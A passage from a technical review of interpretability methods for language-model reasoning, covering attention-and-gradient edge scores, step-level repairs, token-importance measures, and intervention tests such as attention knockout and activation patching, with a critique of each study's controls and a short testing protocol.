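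A language model predicts token t from the final state at position t − 1, so "row t" in the code must refer to the row for position t − 1. If it referred to the row for token t itself, every gradient would be zero, because that position comes too late to affect the loss. The method also needs one backward pass per token, or 4,208 for a trace of average length in Bogdan and colleagues' data.

The method keeps only one row of scores from each of those passes, so the map records only what the current token reads directly. Suppose a question states a price, step 3 copies it, and the summary reads the price from step 3. The map then shows a link from step 3 to the summary but none from the question to the summary, even though the price reached the summary. Good reasoning can therefore have a weak direct link to the question. The target is also always the next word, so a block can score high because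 it affects phrasing, even if it doesn't affect the final answer.

These shares discard the overall size of the scores, so the word "way" after "by the" counts as much as a number the answer depends on, even though the gradients for "way" are tiny.

Pooling makes the result depend on the length of the steps. Suppose a step has 10 tokens, and half of each token's share goes to tokens in the same step. The block on the diagonal has 10 × 10 entries that add up to 5, so its mean is 0.05. For a 40-token step with the same split, the mean is 20 / 1,600 = 0.0125. The shorter step's mean is four times as high only because the sum is divided by the number of entries. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, as Xu and colleagues do, doesn't remove this effect, since a wrong solution may have shorter steps or a shorter summary.

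They report two patterns in wrong solutions. In the first, Shallow Lock-in, influence in the early layers stays mostly within the current step and its neighbours, and the question and earlier steps have less influence. The second, Deep Decay, appears in the late layers. The influence of the reasoning steps falls with depth in both right and wrong solutions, but it falls faster in the wrong ones, where the summary is influenced mostly by itself and the last few steps. GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B all show both patterns. The evidence consists of example maps and averages by layer, which don't show how often one could identify a wrong solution from its map alone.

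### From diagnosis to repair

Xu and colleagues used these patterns to design StepFlow, a repair that changes the model's computation as it generates text and needs no training. It has one part for the early layers and one for the late layers.

The early part sets a minimum for attention to older context in the first quarter of the layers. While the model is reasoning, the question must get a share of at least

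τ = min( √( q / (q + r) ), 0.15 )

where q is the number of question tokens and r is the number of reasoning tokens so far. The cap of 0.15 applies until the reasoning is about 43 times as long as the question, so the minimum is usually just 15%. Suppose a head gives 3% of its attention to the question, 92% to the reasoning and 5% to everything else. StepFlow multiplies the weights on the question by 5, which brings them to 15%, and scales those on the reasoning down to 80%. The other 5% stays as it was. The formula has no valid solution when the other tokens hold more than 85%, which can happen if they include an attention sink, a position such as the first token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content.

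The late part operates in the last quarter of the layers. At the start of each new reasoning step, it averages the previous step's value vectors, multiplies the average by 0.06 and adds the result to the hidden state of the new step's first token. These value vectors have not passed through the output matrix, which normally converts the heads' output into the form the hidden state uses, so it is unclear how much of the previous step's content later layers can recover from them.

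The gains in accuracy are real but uneven. R1-Distill-32B rose from 54.9% to 66.7% on AIME25, a set of competition math problems, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the previous year's set. Its gains on the other four benchmarks ranged from 1.3 to 5.8 points. Xu and colleagues ran each of the 30 AIME25 problems 16 times. For GPT-OSS-20B, which rose from 62.0% to 69.2%, they report 95% intervals of about four points on either side of each figure. We would expect intervals of that width from 480 independent answers, but with only 30 distinct problems, it is much less certain how the method would perform on new ones.

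Extra compute doesn't explain StepFlow's gain. StepFlow increases the compute needed for generation by about 35%, so a fair comparison gives the unmodified model the same increase. Averaged over the two AIME sets, R1-Distill-32B scored 63.8% without changes, 65.0% when allowed to write correspondingly longer solutions, and 70.6% with StepFlow. A majority vote over eight solutions scored 70.2% but took eight times the compute.

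Another control placed the step boundaries at random. The table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Condition | R1-Distill-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No StepFlow | 62.1 | 65.2 | 58.1 |
| Random boundaries | 62.5 | 66.8 | 59.5 |
| Detected boundaries | 64.5 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

Using random step boundaries removed between 69% and 83% of the gain. On GPT-OSS-20B, the resulting score was almost the same as the 66.7% that the early part achieved alone in a separate test. This makes sense because only the late part uses step boundaries. It apparently needs real ones, either because the average then covers a complete thought or because the start of a sentence is a good place to add something. Xu and colleagues ran this control only on GPQA-Diamond, so it doesn't cover the larger gain on AIME25.

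These results support StepFlow as a way to raise accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the two patterns cause wrong answers, because StepFlow's changes don't closely match the measurements used to identify the patterns. Edge scores need a loss on a token that the model has not yet written, so StepFlow's early part uses raw attention instead. During reasoning, that part also treats all reasoning tokens as one group. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the current step and 32% to earlier steps, raising the question's share from 3% to 15% changes these shares to about 52% and 28%. The current step still gets nearly twice as much attention as all earlier steps combined, so half of Shallow Lock-in remains.

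The mismatch is greater in the late layers. Deep Decay is mainly a weak connection between the reasoning and the summary, but StepFlow's late-layer component acts only at boundaries within the reasoning. While the model writes the summary, StepFlow acts directly only in the early layers, where it guarantees the reasoning a minimum share of attention.

Xu and colleagues call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved" and offer three reasons to believe it, including that StepFlow's two parts help by different amounts on different benchmarks and that accuracy is highest when StepFlow covers only the first and last quarters of the layers. On AIME25, R1-Distill-32B's accuracy falls to 64.0% when the coverage widens to thirds and to 62.3% when it widens to halves. But these tests only widened the range of layers. Applying the early part to the late layers, or either part to the middle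 layers, would have better tested whether the diagnosed layers are the right ones.

The third reason comes from sorting the corrected mistakes by hand. Errors in carrying a result or premise forward made up 72% of them, and conceptual errors made up 10% to 14%. Xu and colleagues conclude that StepFlow corrects the first kind at five to seven times the rate of the second. This follows only if both kinds were equally common among the original mistakes, because a repair that fixed errors at random would also fix mostly the common ones.

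One of their worked cases doesn't support the account at all. The question gives the orbital periods of two planets as 3.5 and 2 and asks for the ratio of their temperatures. The two derivations end with

without StepFlow: T₄/T₂ = (2 / 3.5)^(1/3)

with StepFlow: T₄/T₂ = (3.5 / 2)^(−1/3)

These are the same number, about 0.83, which is option C. The answer key printed with the case gives B (0.75). With StepFlow, the model computes 0.833 but then chooses B, so it is marked correct for an answer that contradicts its own calculation. Without StepFlow, it chooses A (0.69), which comes from using 2/3 as the exponent, so it probably made an error after the last line shown. The key may contain a misprint, but as printed, the case doesn't show a repaired derivation.

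A second case, a problem about complex numbers, is clearer. The unmodified model correctly derives a term of 36 sin θ but leaves it out of the sum, while the run with StepFlow keeps the term and reaches the right answer, 540. Better access to earlier steps should prevent this sort of mistake. But this is only one pair of runs, and the model gets many such problems right in some runs and wrong in others.

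### Two measures that use only attention

Calculating gradients for every token takes a lot of compute. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights from a single forward pass over the finished text. It first calculates how far back each head attends on average. The 30% of heads with the shortest reach form a local group, and the 30% with the longest reach form a global group. The paper then averages the attention matrices within each group and computes one measure from each average.

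Windowed average attention distance describes the token that does the reading:

WAAD(t) = sum over s ≤ t of A_local(t, s) × min(t − s, 10)

Suppose a token gives 0.7 of its attention to the token just before it, 0.2 to the one before that and 0.1 to a token 50 places back. WAAD caps each distance at 10 so that a single very distant token doesn't dominate, which makes this token's score 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.1. If the token gave 0.3 to its neighbour and 0.7 to the distant token, its score would be 7.3. WAAD tends to be high where a new phrase begins and low inside a phrase whose continuation is nearly automatic.

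Future attention influence describes the token that later ones read:

FAI(s) = mean of A_global(t, s) over later tokens t within a chosen range

The range runs from 10 to 100 tokens ahead in the training experiments and to the end of the text in the analysis. FAI is a column average, so it measures broadcasting. WAAD is only loosely related to aggregation, since a token can attend far back and still attend to a single position.

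Li and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the model attends to earlier text to plan a phrase, then writes a token that later tokens keep attending to. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base, 52.5% of FAI peaks coincided with or followed a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 40.2% and 30.0%. Both rates are above chance, but nearly half of the FAI peaks in Qwen and about 60% in Llama don't fit this pattern.

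One experiment tested whether high-FAI tokens matter by replacing tokens in solutions to 70 school mathematics problems. Each replacement forced the model to write another of its likely candidates at a chosen position and continue from there. The word overlap between the new and old continuations averaged 0.534 after replacements at high-FAI positions and 0.631 at low-FAI positions, where 1 means the same set of words. The high-FAI replacement changed the text more in 87.14% of trials, which matches 61 of the 70 problems.

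The test measures the effect of choosing a different word. In one solution that began with "how much" a man spends on yogurt, Li and colleagues changed "much" to "many". The model then had to write about how many yogurts he eats, and it reached the same answer by another route. Changing "over" to "in" in "over 30 days" did not change the rest of the text. English grammar explains much of that difference. Replacing a word also changes the token's hidden states at every layer at once, so the test can't show which of those states later tokens used, or whether removing the information in the original state would have affected them. Testing that would require changing the hidden state while keeping the word the same.

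In this example, the influential word is also the fourth word in the solution, and the harmless one is the ninth. A fairer comparison would match the two words' positions and how much each replacement changes the sentence's meaning.

### Masking and rewarding high-flow tokens

FlowTracer ranks tokens by how much attention-based flow passes through them from question to answer. Dong and colleagues tested the ranking on Qwen3-4B with 500 school mathematics problems. They cut each solution off at a random point, blocked attention to 20% of the tokens before the cut, and had the model regenerate the rest. Unlike replacing words, blocking attention leaves the text unchanged but removes access to those tokens' hidden states.

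| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow, 20% | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow, 20% | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The order is as predicted and the differences are large. Some answers would change without any blocking, because the model samples its words at random, but the bottom row suggests this accounts for at most a third of the changes in the top row.

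An answer can change without changing its correctness only if one wrong answer replaces another. In the top row, this happened in 45.9 − 14.9 = 31% of cases, so at least 31% of the original answers were wrong or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Most of the answer changes in that row therefore came from problems that the model had already failed. The second column, which measures changes in correctness, is more informative about reasoning. There, the figure for high-flow tokens is over three times the random figure, a larger ratio than in the first column.

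The table doesn't show whether the flow calculation is needed. Dong and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative, blocking the tokens with the largest plain column sums. They also didn't match the groups by type of token. High-flow tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names, while low-flow tokens are mostly ordinary nouns and verbs. In one case, blocking the high-flow tokens left the model unable to use its own result that 84 pages of a book remained, and it wrote repetitive text before answering 120. Losing access to the 84 could explain this, but so could the difficulty of continuing a text with most of its structure hidden.

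A second experiment used the rankings in reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in incorrect solutions less likely. The standard method, GRPO, gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame. FlowTracer multiplies that credit or blame by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3 model, with solutions limited to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who used the same baseline and benchmarks.

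| Tokens with extra credit | 4B, 1,000 | 8B, 1,000 | 4B, 8,000 | 8B, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 39.6 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| Largest gradient | 36.7 | 40.0 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Attention | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 50.9 |
| FlowTracer | 39.4 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 52.5 |
| WAAD and FAI combined | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 | not reported |

FlowTracer leads in every column, but its margin depends on the attention-based rule used for comparison. The "Attention" row matches the results of Li and colleagues' variant that uses WAAD alone. Their best variant gives credit to high-FAI tokens and passes some of it back to the tokens that introduce them. FlowTracer leads this variant by 0.2 points with short solutions, which is too small to mean much without repeated training runs. With long solutions, it leads by 1.3 points on the one model tested, so following routes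 through several tokens may help more in longer text.

Gradient selection did worse than standard training in two of the four columns. This result doesn't test edge scores, because gradient selection ranks tokens by the size of a gradient and doesn't use attention links. None of these experiments assigned extra credit according to attention times gradient.

Both groups got their best results from the middle third of the layers. On the 4B model, Li and colleagues' combined rule averaged 39.2 with attention from the middle layers, 36.6 with the bottom layers, 36.4 with the top layers and 35.1 with all layers. The last three scores are below the 37.1 reached by standard training, which does not select tokens. The choice of heads mattered about as much, since averaging over all heads instead of using the local and global groups lowered the score from 39.2 to 36.5. FlowTracer averages over all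 heads and still reached 39.4, which is some evidence that its flow calculation removes noise that Li and colleagues had to remove by selecting heads.

Better training results are indirect evidence that a token's hidden state is influential. Extra credit changes how likely the model is to produce a token, and learning to produce that token at the right moment can be useful even if later positions use little information from its hidden state.

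### Delimiters as hubs

Dong and colleagues also divided the tokens into delimiters, such as punctuation and line breaks, and content tokens, and gave extra credit to the 40% with the highest flow within each group. On the 4B model with short solutions, standard training averaged 37.1. Crediting only delimiters raised the average to 38.8, crediting only content tokens raised it to 37.6, and crediting the full set raised it to 39.4. Delimiters alone therefore gained 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the full set.

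A full stop has no mathematical content, but its hidden state can summarize the sentence before it, much as the colon before a label summarizes an example in a few-shot prompt. For instance, later steps could retrieve the 36 from the hidden state of a line break after "12 + 24 = 36 pages".

Alternatively, delimiters might attract attention without passing on much information, as BERT's separator token does. FlowTracer would still count them as hubs because it uses only attention weights. The masking test is evidence against this for the high-flow tokens as a whole, but it blocked delimiters together with operators and variable names, so it doesn't show what the delimiters contributed. Edge scores could help, because a delimiter that passes on no information should score near zero.

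The training experiment also lacks a simple control that gives extra credit to every delimiter, or to randomly chosen ones. If either version also scored about 38.8, a short list of punctuation marks could largely replace FlowTracer.

### Receiver heads and planning sentences

Bogdan and colleagues looked for hubs among sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the attention between the tokens of every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, excluding the four nearest. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some concentrate it on a few sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much higher than the rest.

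In 20 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the sentences that received the most attention from these heads were mostly plans, doubts and checks, such as "Let me convert it step by step again." Sentences that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation received less attention, although calculations made up about a third of all sentences. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern more weakly.

Li and colleagues compared receiver heads with their own group of global heads. Of the peaks found with receiver heads, 60.8% were also peaks for the global heads, against 22.4% expected by chance. This overlap makes it less likely that the hubs depend on one way of selecting heads. But both sets of peaks are based on attention from later tokens in the same model, so the overlap isn't independent evidence that the hubs matter.

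Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure a sentence's effect on later ones. They had the model replace the sentence with a different one and continue many times, and measured how the later text changed. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences averaged 0.22. It was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so the relationship is consistent but weak, and the score would be a poor substitute for resampling when judging whether a particular sentence matters. The main advantage of attention is that it takes less computation. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that resampling requires hundreds of continuations per prompt and proposes another shortcut. Small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states could identify the important sentences, so the states seem to hold some information about which steps matter.

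Bogdan and colleagues also removed attention heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems that the model solved some of the time. With all 1,920 heads, accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 256 receiver heads reduced it to 48.8%, and removing 256 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 52.7%. With 512 heads removed, accuracy was 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for the others. The difference between the two groups was clear only at 512 heads. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the model can do without many of them, perhaps because a long solution gives it many chances to recover from an error.

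Position affects these scores in two opposite ways. The causal mask favours early sentences, as it does early tokens in column sums, but late sentences score higher because they are closer on average to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects undermined their findings, though their only correction was to leave out the four nearest sentences.

Delimiters and planning sentences could both be hubs, since a later step might draw information about a plan mainly from the full stop at the end of the planning sentence. Averaging over a sentence of about 29 tokens hides which of them attracted the attention. Identifying a hidden state requires both its layer and its token position, and pooling over either one loses that detail. Step-Saliency keeps the layers but merges the positions within a step, while FlowTracer keeps the positions but averages over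 layers.

The methods are more useful in sequence. A 4,208-token solution from a 48-layer model contains about 202,000 hidden states. If a sentence-level map picks out five sentences of average length, they contain about 146 tokens, or roughly 7,000 states. One backward pass from the loss on the final answer gives each state's inflow and outflow, and shows whether the strongest links leave from the full stop or the words before it, and at which layers. The shortlist will still miss any sentence that, like the thirteenth in the base-16 problem, mattered mainly because it influenced what the model wrote next.

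## Testing by intervention whether a located state matters

Suppose the scores for the film-review prompt rank the state of "Positive" after layer 20 near the top. Four interventions can test different claims about that state. Blocking the links into its position tests whether the model's output depends on information arriving there from other positions, and blocking the links out tests whether the output depends on information passing from there to other positions. Replacing the state with one from another prompt tests whether it carries a particular piece of information. Keeping the state and removing the others tests whether it is enough to produce the output.

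Kadem and Zheng trace the reasoning behind such tests to two criteria from Jacovi and Goldberg. If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts it marks as important should hurt performance a lot, and removing the parts it marks as unimportant should hardly hurt it. Both criteria assume that the parts work independently. When two states carry the same information, removing either one alone has little effect, so a null result doesn't prove that a state is useless.

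### Blocking the links into a state

To test whether "Positive" has to collect information, one can set its attention weights on earlier tokens to zero in the layers up to 20 and run the rest of the model normally. Wang and colleagues did this to cut label words off from the example texts. If the cut harms the answer more than a comparable cut elsewhere, the model needed something that this position reads in those layers, though the test doesn't identify what. If nothing changes, the position may have collected nothing useful, another position may have collected the same information, or the information may have arrived before the blocked layers.

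*METER* used this test to check a pattern in its edge scores. Its questions have five options and follow a passage in which annotators marked the evidence. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the scores suggested that information flows from the evidence to the options mainly in the first 24. This flow looked stronger for questions about a cause stated in the passage than for questions about what a new action would cause. Blocking it in layers 1 to 24 lowered accuracy on the stated-cause questions from 82.7% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the new-action questions stayed at about 53%. Blocking it in layers 25 to 36 changed nothing.

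The 25-point drop on cause questions supports the scores, but *METER* reports no control that blocks information flow from other parts of the passage to the options. Some of the drop could come from disturbing the options in general. The new-action questions partly address this concern, because the same intervention left their accuracy unchanged. That accuracy was far above the 20% expected from guessing, so it could have fallen.

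*METER* takes the flat result as a sign that the model answers new-action questions from its own knowledge instead of the passage. The test doesn't establish this, because it blocked only the options from reading the evidence. The question and the answer position also come after the passage and could still read it. The scores are another reason for caution. For correct answers, the evidence-to-option share on new-action questions was about two-thirds of the share on cause questions, yet the effect of blocking fell from 25 points on cause questions to almost nothing on new-action questions. Blocking every later position from reading the evidence would test whether the model needs it.

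### Blocking the links out of a state

Geva and colleagues gave the name "attention knockout" to blocking chosen links in a range of layers. They used it in 2023 on the same models and factual prompts they had used for their gradient scores. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation being asked for, such as ownership, therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

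A drop like this shows that the reader depended on information from that position in those layers, which is stronger evidence of influence than a drop after blocking the links into the position. If there is no drop, the state may be unused, the reader may get the same information elsewhere, or the information may have already reached the reader in layers below the window. The result also depends on which readers are blocked. Blocking only the answer position misses a state that passes its information on through another token. Dong and colleagues avoided this in their masking test of high-flow tokens by blocking all later positions.

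Good controls can make this test convincing, as a recent experiment shows. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a small model without a causal mask that scores all the options for a question in one pass. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, and the model computes the option's score at the marker. The researchers moved each name to another option's description, and their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name on 66.9% of 320 questions. When they blocked the markers' links to their own names in layers 14 to 17 of 28, the rate fell to 16.2%, while accuracy with the names in their proper places hardly changed (90.0% against 90.3%). Blocking the markers' links to the question, the text or the other options in any four-layer window changed the rate by less than six percentage points.

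The same study shows how a small effect can mislead. Khan and colleagues trained another version of the model on examples with shuffled names, and it followed the misplaced name only 11.2% of the time. Blocking its links to the names lowered this to 4.7%, which makes those links look unimportant. But when they blocked the links to the descriptions instead, the model went back to following names on more than half of the questions. The names had been influencing the model all along, but the descriptions had outweighed them.

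### Replacing the state

Replacing a state, usually called activation patching, is more specific than cutting a link, which removes everything the link carries. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy one hidden state from the first run into the second, which then continues. In the "Positive" example, the second prompt could replace "warm and funny" with "cold and clumsy". If this moves the answer towards that of the first prompt, the copied state carried information about the difference, and later layers used it.

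In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this to short logic problems. One prompt stated that A is true, B is false and C means "not A or not B", then asked for the value of C. Changing B to true changes the answer from true to false. They copied states from the original run into the changed run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts per setting in two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The effect was concentrated at the stated truth values in the early layers, at the last token of the logical expression in the middle layers, and at the last token of the query in the late layers. Operators and most other tokens had almost no effect.

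As with the label-word scores, the architecture accounts for part of this pattern. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the changed truth value, and after the last layer, only the final position affects the output, so the effect has to move towards the end of the prompt. The middle stage is more informative, because the information could have spread over the expression's variables and operators or gone straight to the query. Instead, it gathered at the end of the expression, which fits the earlier findings about full stops and the colons before labels.

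Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a model got both versions right. This left 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Llama and Mistral answered only about 64% of the original problems correctly, and guessing would get about half right, so some of their pairs were probably kept because of lucky guesses.

In the same study, when the expression came before the facts, copying the hidden state of its last token from one run to the other had no effect in any layer. This null result does not show whether the state matters, because the causal mask prevents the expression from attending to later facts, so its states were identical in both runs. Before interpreting a null result, one should check that the two states differ.

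An intervention can also show no effect because of its timing. Khan and colleagues copied states from the run with the proper names into the run with misplaced names. The table shows how much of the correct option's lead this restored on two of their four question types, where 1 means it was fully restored.

| Copied states | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
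| Option markers | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Option names | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Repairing the markers at layer 12 didn't help because information from the misplaced names flowed into them again over the next few layers. By layer 24 that information had already reached the markers, so repairing the names there didn't help either. The transfer happened between these two layers, mostly in the layers where the knockout had worked.

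A successful repair shows that the state can shift the answer, but other states may carry the same information. Copying in the opposite direction tests this. If putting the changed state into the original run does not worsen the answer, the model does not need the original state to produce it.

### Keeping only the state

Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, studied which hidden states one model should send to another. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on multiple-choice exam questions up to a chosen layer, set either one token's state or all the other tokens' states to zero, and then ran the remaining layers. The last token's state mattered most, especially in the later layers.

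As in the logic experiment, the architecture makes this result inevitable near the top. Lower down, zeroing a state has side effects. In a Llama model, a zero state produces a zero key and a zero value. Other positions still give it some attention, because zero is an ordinary match score, but they receive no information from it. In the next layer, the zeroed position spreads its own attention evenly over every position it can read, so its state starts to fill again. Zeroing the last token's state at an early layer leaves many layers for it to recover, which may be one reason it appears less important there.

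If a model still answers well when only one state is kept at a layer, that state is enough from that layer on. Failure is much weaker evidence that the state is unimportant, because the test also removes the question, the format and the first token, which receives much of the attention from many heads. The model may need the state but also need some of what was removed.

A gentler version leaves all the states intact and limits what the answer position can read. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked it from reading all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived if the subject's last token stayed readable, and typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability if that token was blocked. Reading the last token was therefore enough, given the rest of the prompt.

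They also restricted the last position to reading only one or two positions in the prompt. Without this restriction, the attention output at the last position pointed to the predicted answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. This fell to 44.4% when the last position could read only itself and the subject's last token, and to zero when it could read only the first token of the prompt. The last position and the subject's last token therefore supplied much of the information the attention output needed to point to the answer.

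### Renormalising the row and choosing the layers

Cutting a link can either leave the other weights in the row as they are or raise them until they add up to 1 again. In the earlier worked example, the last colon gave weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to "Sentiment", "Positive" and "Negative". Setting the 0.3 to zero after the softmax leaves the other two at 0.6 and 0.1. Setting the match score to minus infinity before the softmax, as Geva and colleagues did, raises them to 0.86 and 0.14. With the gradient from that example, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.30 if the other weights stay the same and 0.41 if they grow.

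The edge score holds the other weights fixed, so the direct way to check it is to cut the edge without renormalising. Renormalising keeps the head's weights summing to one, but it also increases every remaining weight. This matters most when the cut includes an attention sink. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, blocking that token makes the head's other weights ten times as large. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually hurt the prediction, whichever word was there. When they left that position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

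Later tokens should still be able to attend to the first token unless the test is about that token. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks attention to everything except the first and the current token, on the grounds that this keeps the model working fairly normally.

The number of layers to block is a compromise. Blocking the words outside the subject in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no visible effect, but blocking them in wider windows did. *Map the Flow* (2025) found the same in models that answer questions about video, where blocking one layer had little effect but windows of 5, 9 and 13 layers did. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, used seven layers because windows of one or three gave weak, noisy drops and a window of eleven blurred the location. A fixed width also covers a different share of the layers in different models.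 *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) notes that nine layers make up 37.5% of a small model.

Single layers are still worth testing. In Laya, blocking the name links in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of following names by 41 points, compared with 51 for the four-layer window. If only a wide window has an effect, the test has located a position and a range of layers rather than a single hidden state.

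### Controls

Many studies use random tokens as the control for the chosen token, but this is a weak test. In the film-review prompt, a random token will usually be an ordinary word such as "a" or "minute". Suppose such a word gets 1% of the answer position's attention and "Positive" gets 20%. Blocking "Positive" then removes twenty times as much attention and, if the remaining weights are renormalised, raises each of them by a quarter. This would probably do more damage to the prediction even if "Positive" carried no special information. A larger effect than that of random words therefore shows only that the token matters more than a typical word, and ranking tokens by plain attention might have found it just as well.

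A better control token resembles the chosen token in position, type and the attention it receives, and the cut should cover the same layers and a similar number of links. For "Positive", the preceding colon is close in position and "Negative" is similar in type. A third token could be chosen because it receives similar attention. No token matches on all three, so experiments should use several controls and show the result for each.

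It is easy to overlook the position of control tokens. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that one of its experiments inserted the tokens of interest at boundaries in the text but the control tokens at random places, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the token from that of its location. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) has a neater design. It blocks attention from the name of a cultural identity to an item associated with it, and the control blocks attention from another identity to the same item, so the two conditions differ only in whether the identity and the item are associated.

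Matching control heads for attention can also change the conclusion. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compared selected attention heads in vision-language models with random heads from the same layers and with heads that had similar levels of attention between two images. In three of four comparisons, the attention-matched heads did about as well as the random ones, but in the fourth they closed about 40% of the gap between the random and selected heads. In that case, part of the selected heads' advantage over random heads came from how much they attended.

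A layer sometimes has too few other heads to form a matched control set. When Bogdan and colleagues removed 512 receiver heads, these made up most of the heads in some late layers, so the control set for those layers had to include some receiver heads. This overlap makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Some models perform much worse whichever attention heads are removed. Chen and colleagues removed heads that seemed to retrieve facts and, as a control, heads with no assigned role. In Qwen3, removing the chosen heads did far more harm than removing the control heads. In Mistral, both removals sharply reduced performance, so without the control the chosen heads would have seemed especially important.

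Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested heads in GPT-2 small with stricter controls. Huang used half of the prompts to choose the five heads that mattered most for copying a word, then removed each in turn on the other half. The log-probability of the right word fell by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412. But removing the five heads also hurt arithmetic, so testing copying alone could have suggested that they were specific to copying. A larger run gave no good evidence that they mattered more for copying than random heads (p = 0.27).

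### A short protocol

1. Write down the prediction first: which state, which layers, and how much the signed score implies the loss should change. Khan and colleagues did this, and 9 of the 12 predictions they could check were wrong. They had expected the model to read names in the first third of its layers.
2. Choose the states on one set of prompts and test them on another.
3. Measure the log-probability of the answer or a difference between logits, and give accuracy alongside. Accuracy can hide an effect at either extreme. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no cut could lower its score.
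4. Check the code. Copying a state onto itself should change nothing. Huang found an existing program that zeroed part of the attention output after the model had already mixed the heads together. Its results had almost no correlation with those of the corrected version (0.06), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.
5. Block the links into the position below the chosen layer, then the links out of it above that layer. Try windows of one, five and nine layers, and leave the first token readable.
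6. Repeat every cut on the matched controls, and on a task that shouldn't need the state.
7. Patch the state from a prompt that differs in one respect, in both directions, after checking that the two states differ.
8. Test whether the state is enough by leaving it as the only readable one of its kind, for example the only readable label word.
9. Compare scores and effects over the whole range, including states with low scores. Testing only the top of the ranking can't reveal what the scores missed.

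If a link has a high score but cutting it has no effect, a partial cut can help explain why. For a link with a signed score of −0.30, reducing its weight by a tenth without renormalising should raise the loss by about 0.03. If the loss rises by that much but the full cut has little effect, the slope changes as the weight is reduced further. If even a 1% reduction doesn't match the score, the most likely cause is a bug in the code. If both the small and the full cut match the score but blocking the whole position does nothing, other links may be compensating, which one can test by blocking the suspected substitutes at the same time. A low score with a large effect is a reason to check the heads separately, because their scores may have cancelled out.

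Any disagreement between the score and the intervention belongs in the results, along with its size. For example, a state might rank third of 1,617, while blocking its outgoing links lowers the log-probability by only 0.02, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for the matched controls. It also helps to report agreement separately for layers and heads. In Laya, the attention that markers gave to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking, measured over 13 overlapping windows of layers. Across its 448 heads, the correlation between attention and the effect of removing a head was 0.01. Those figures are for raw attention, but edge scores could also locate the right layers while ranking individual heads no better than chance.

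## Errors that come from the arithmetic of the score

When an edge score disagrees with the result of an intervention, the score's formula is often the reason. It multiplies one attention weight by one slope, so it leaves out the other weights in the row, the curvature of the loss, and any other part of the model that could take over the link's function.

### Weights that have to sum to 1

Blocking a source before the softmax raises the position's other weights, but the edge score holds them fixed. To estimate the effect of such a cut, write A(j) for the weight on source j, v(j) for its value vector, and o for the head's output. Removing source j and dividing the remaining weights by 1 − A(j) gives a new output:

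o′ = (o − A(j) v(j)) / (1 − A(j))

Subtracting o and taking the dot product with the gradient g gives the first-order change in the target:

change in L ≈ −A(j) / (1 − A(j)) × (g · v(j) − g · o)

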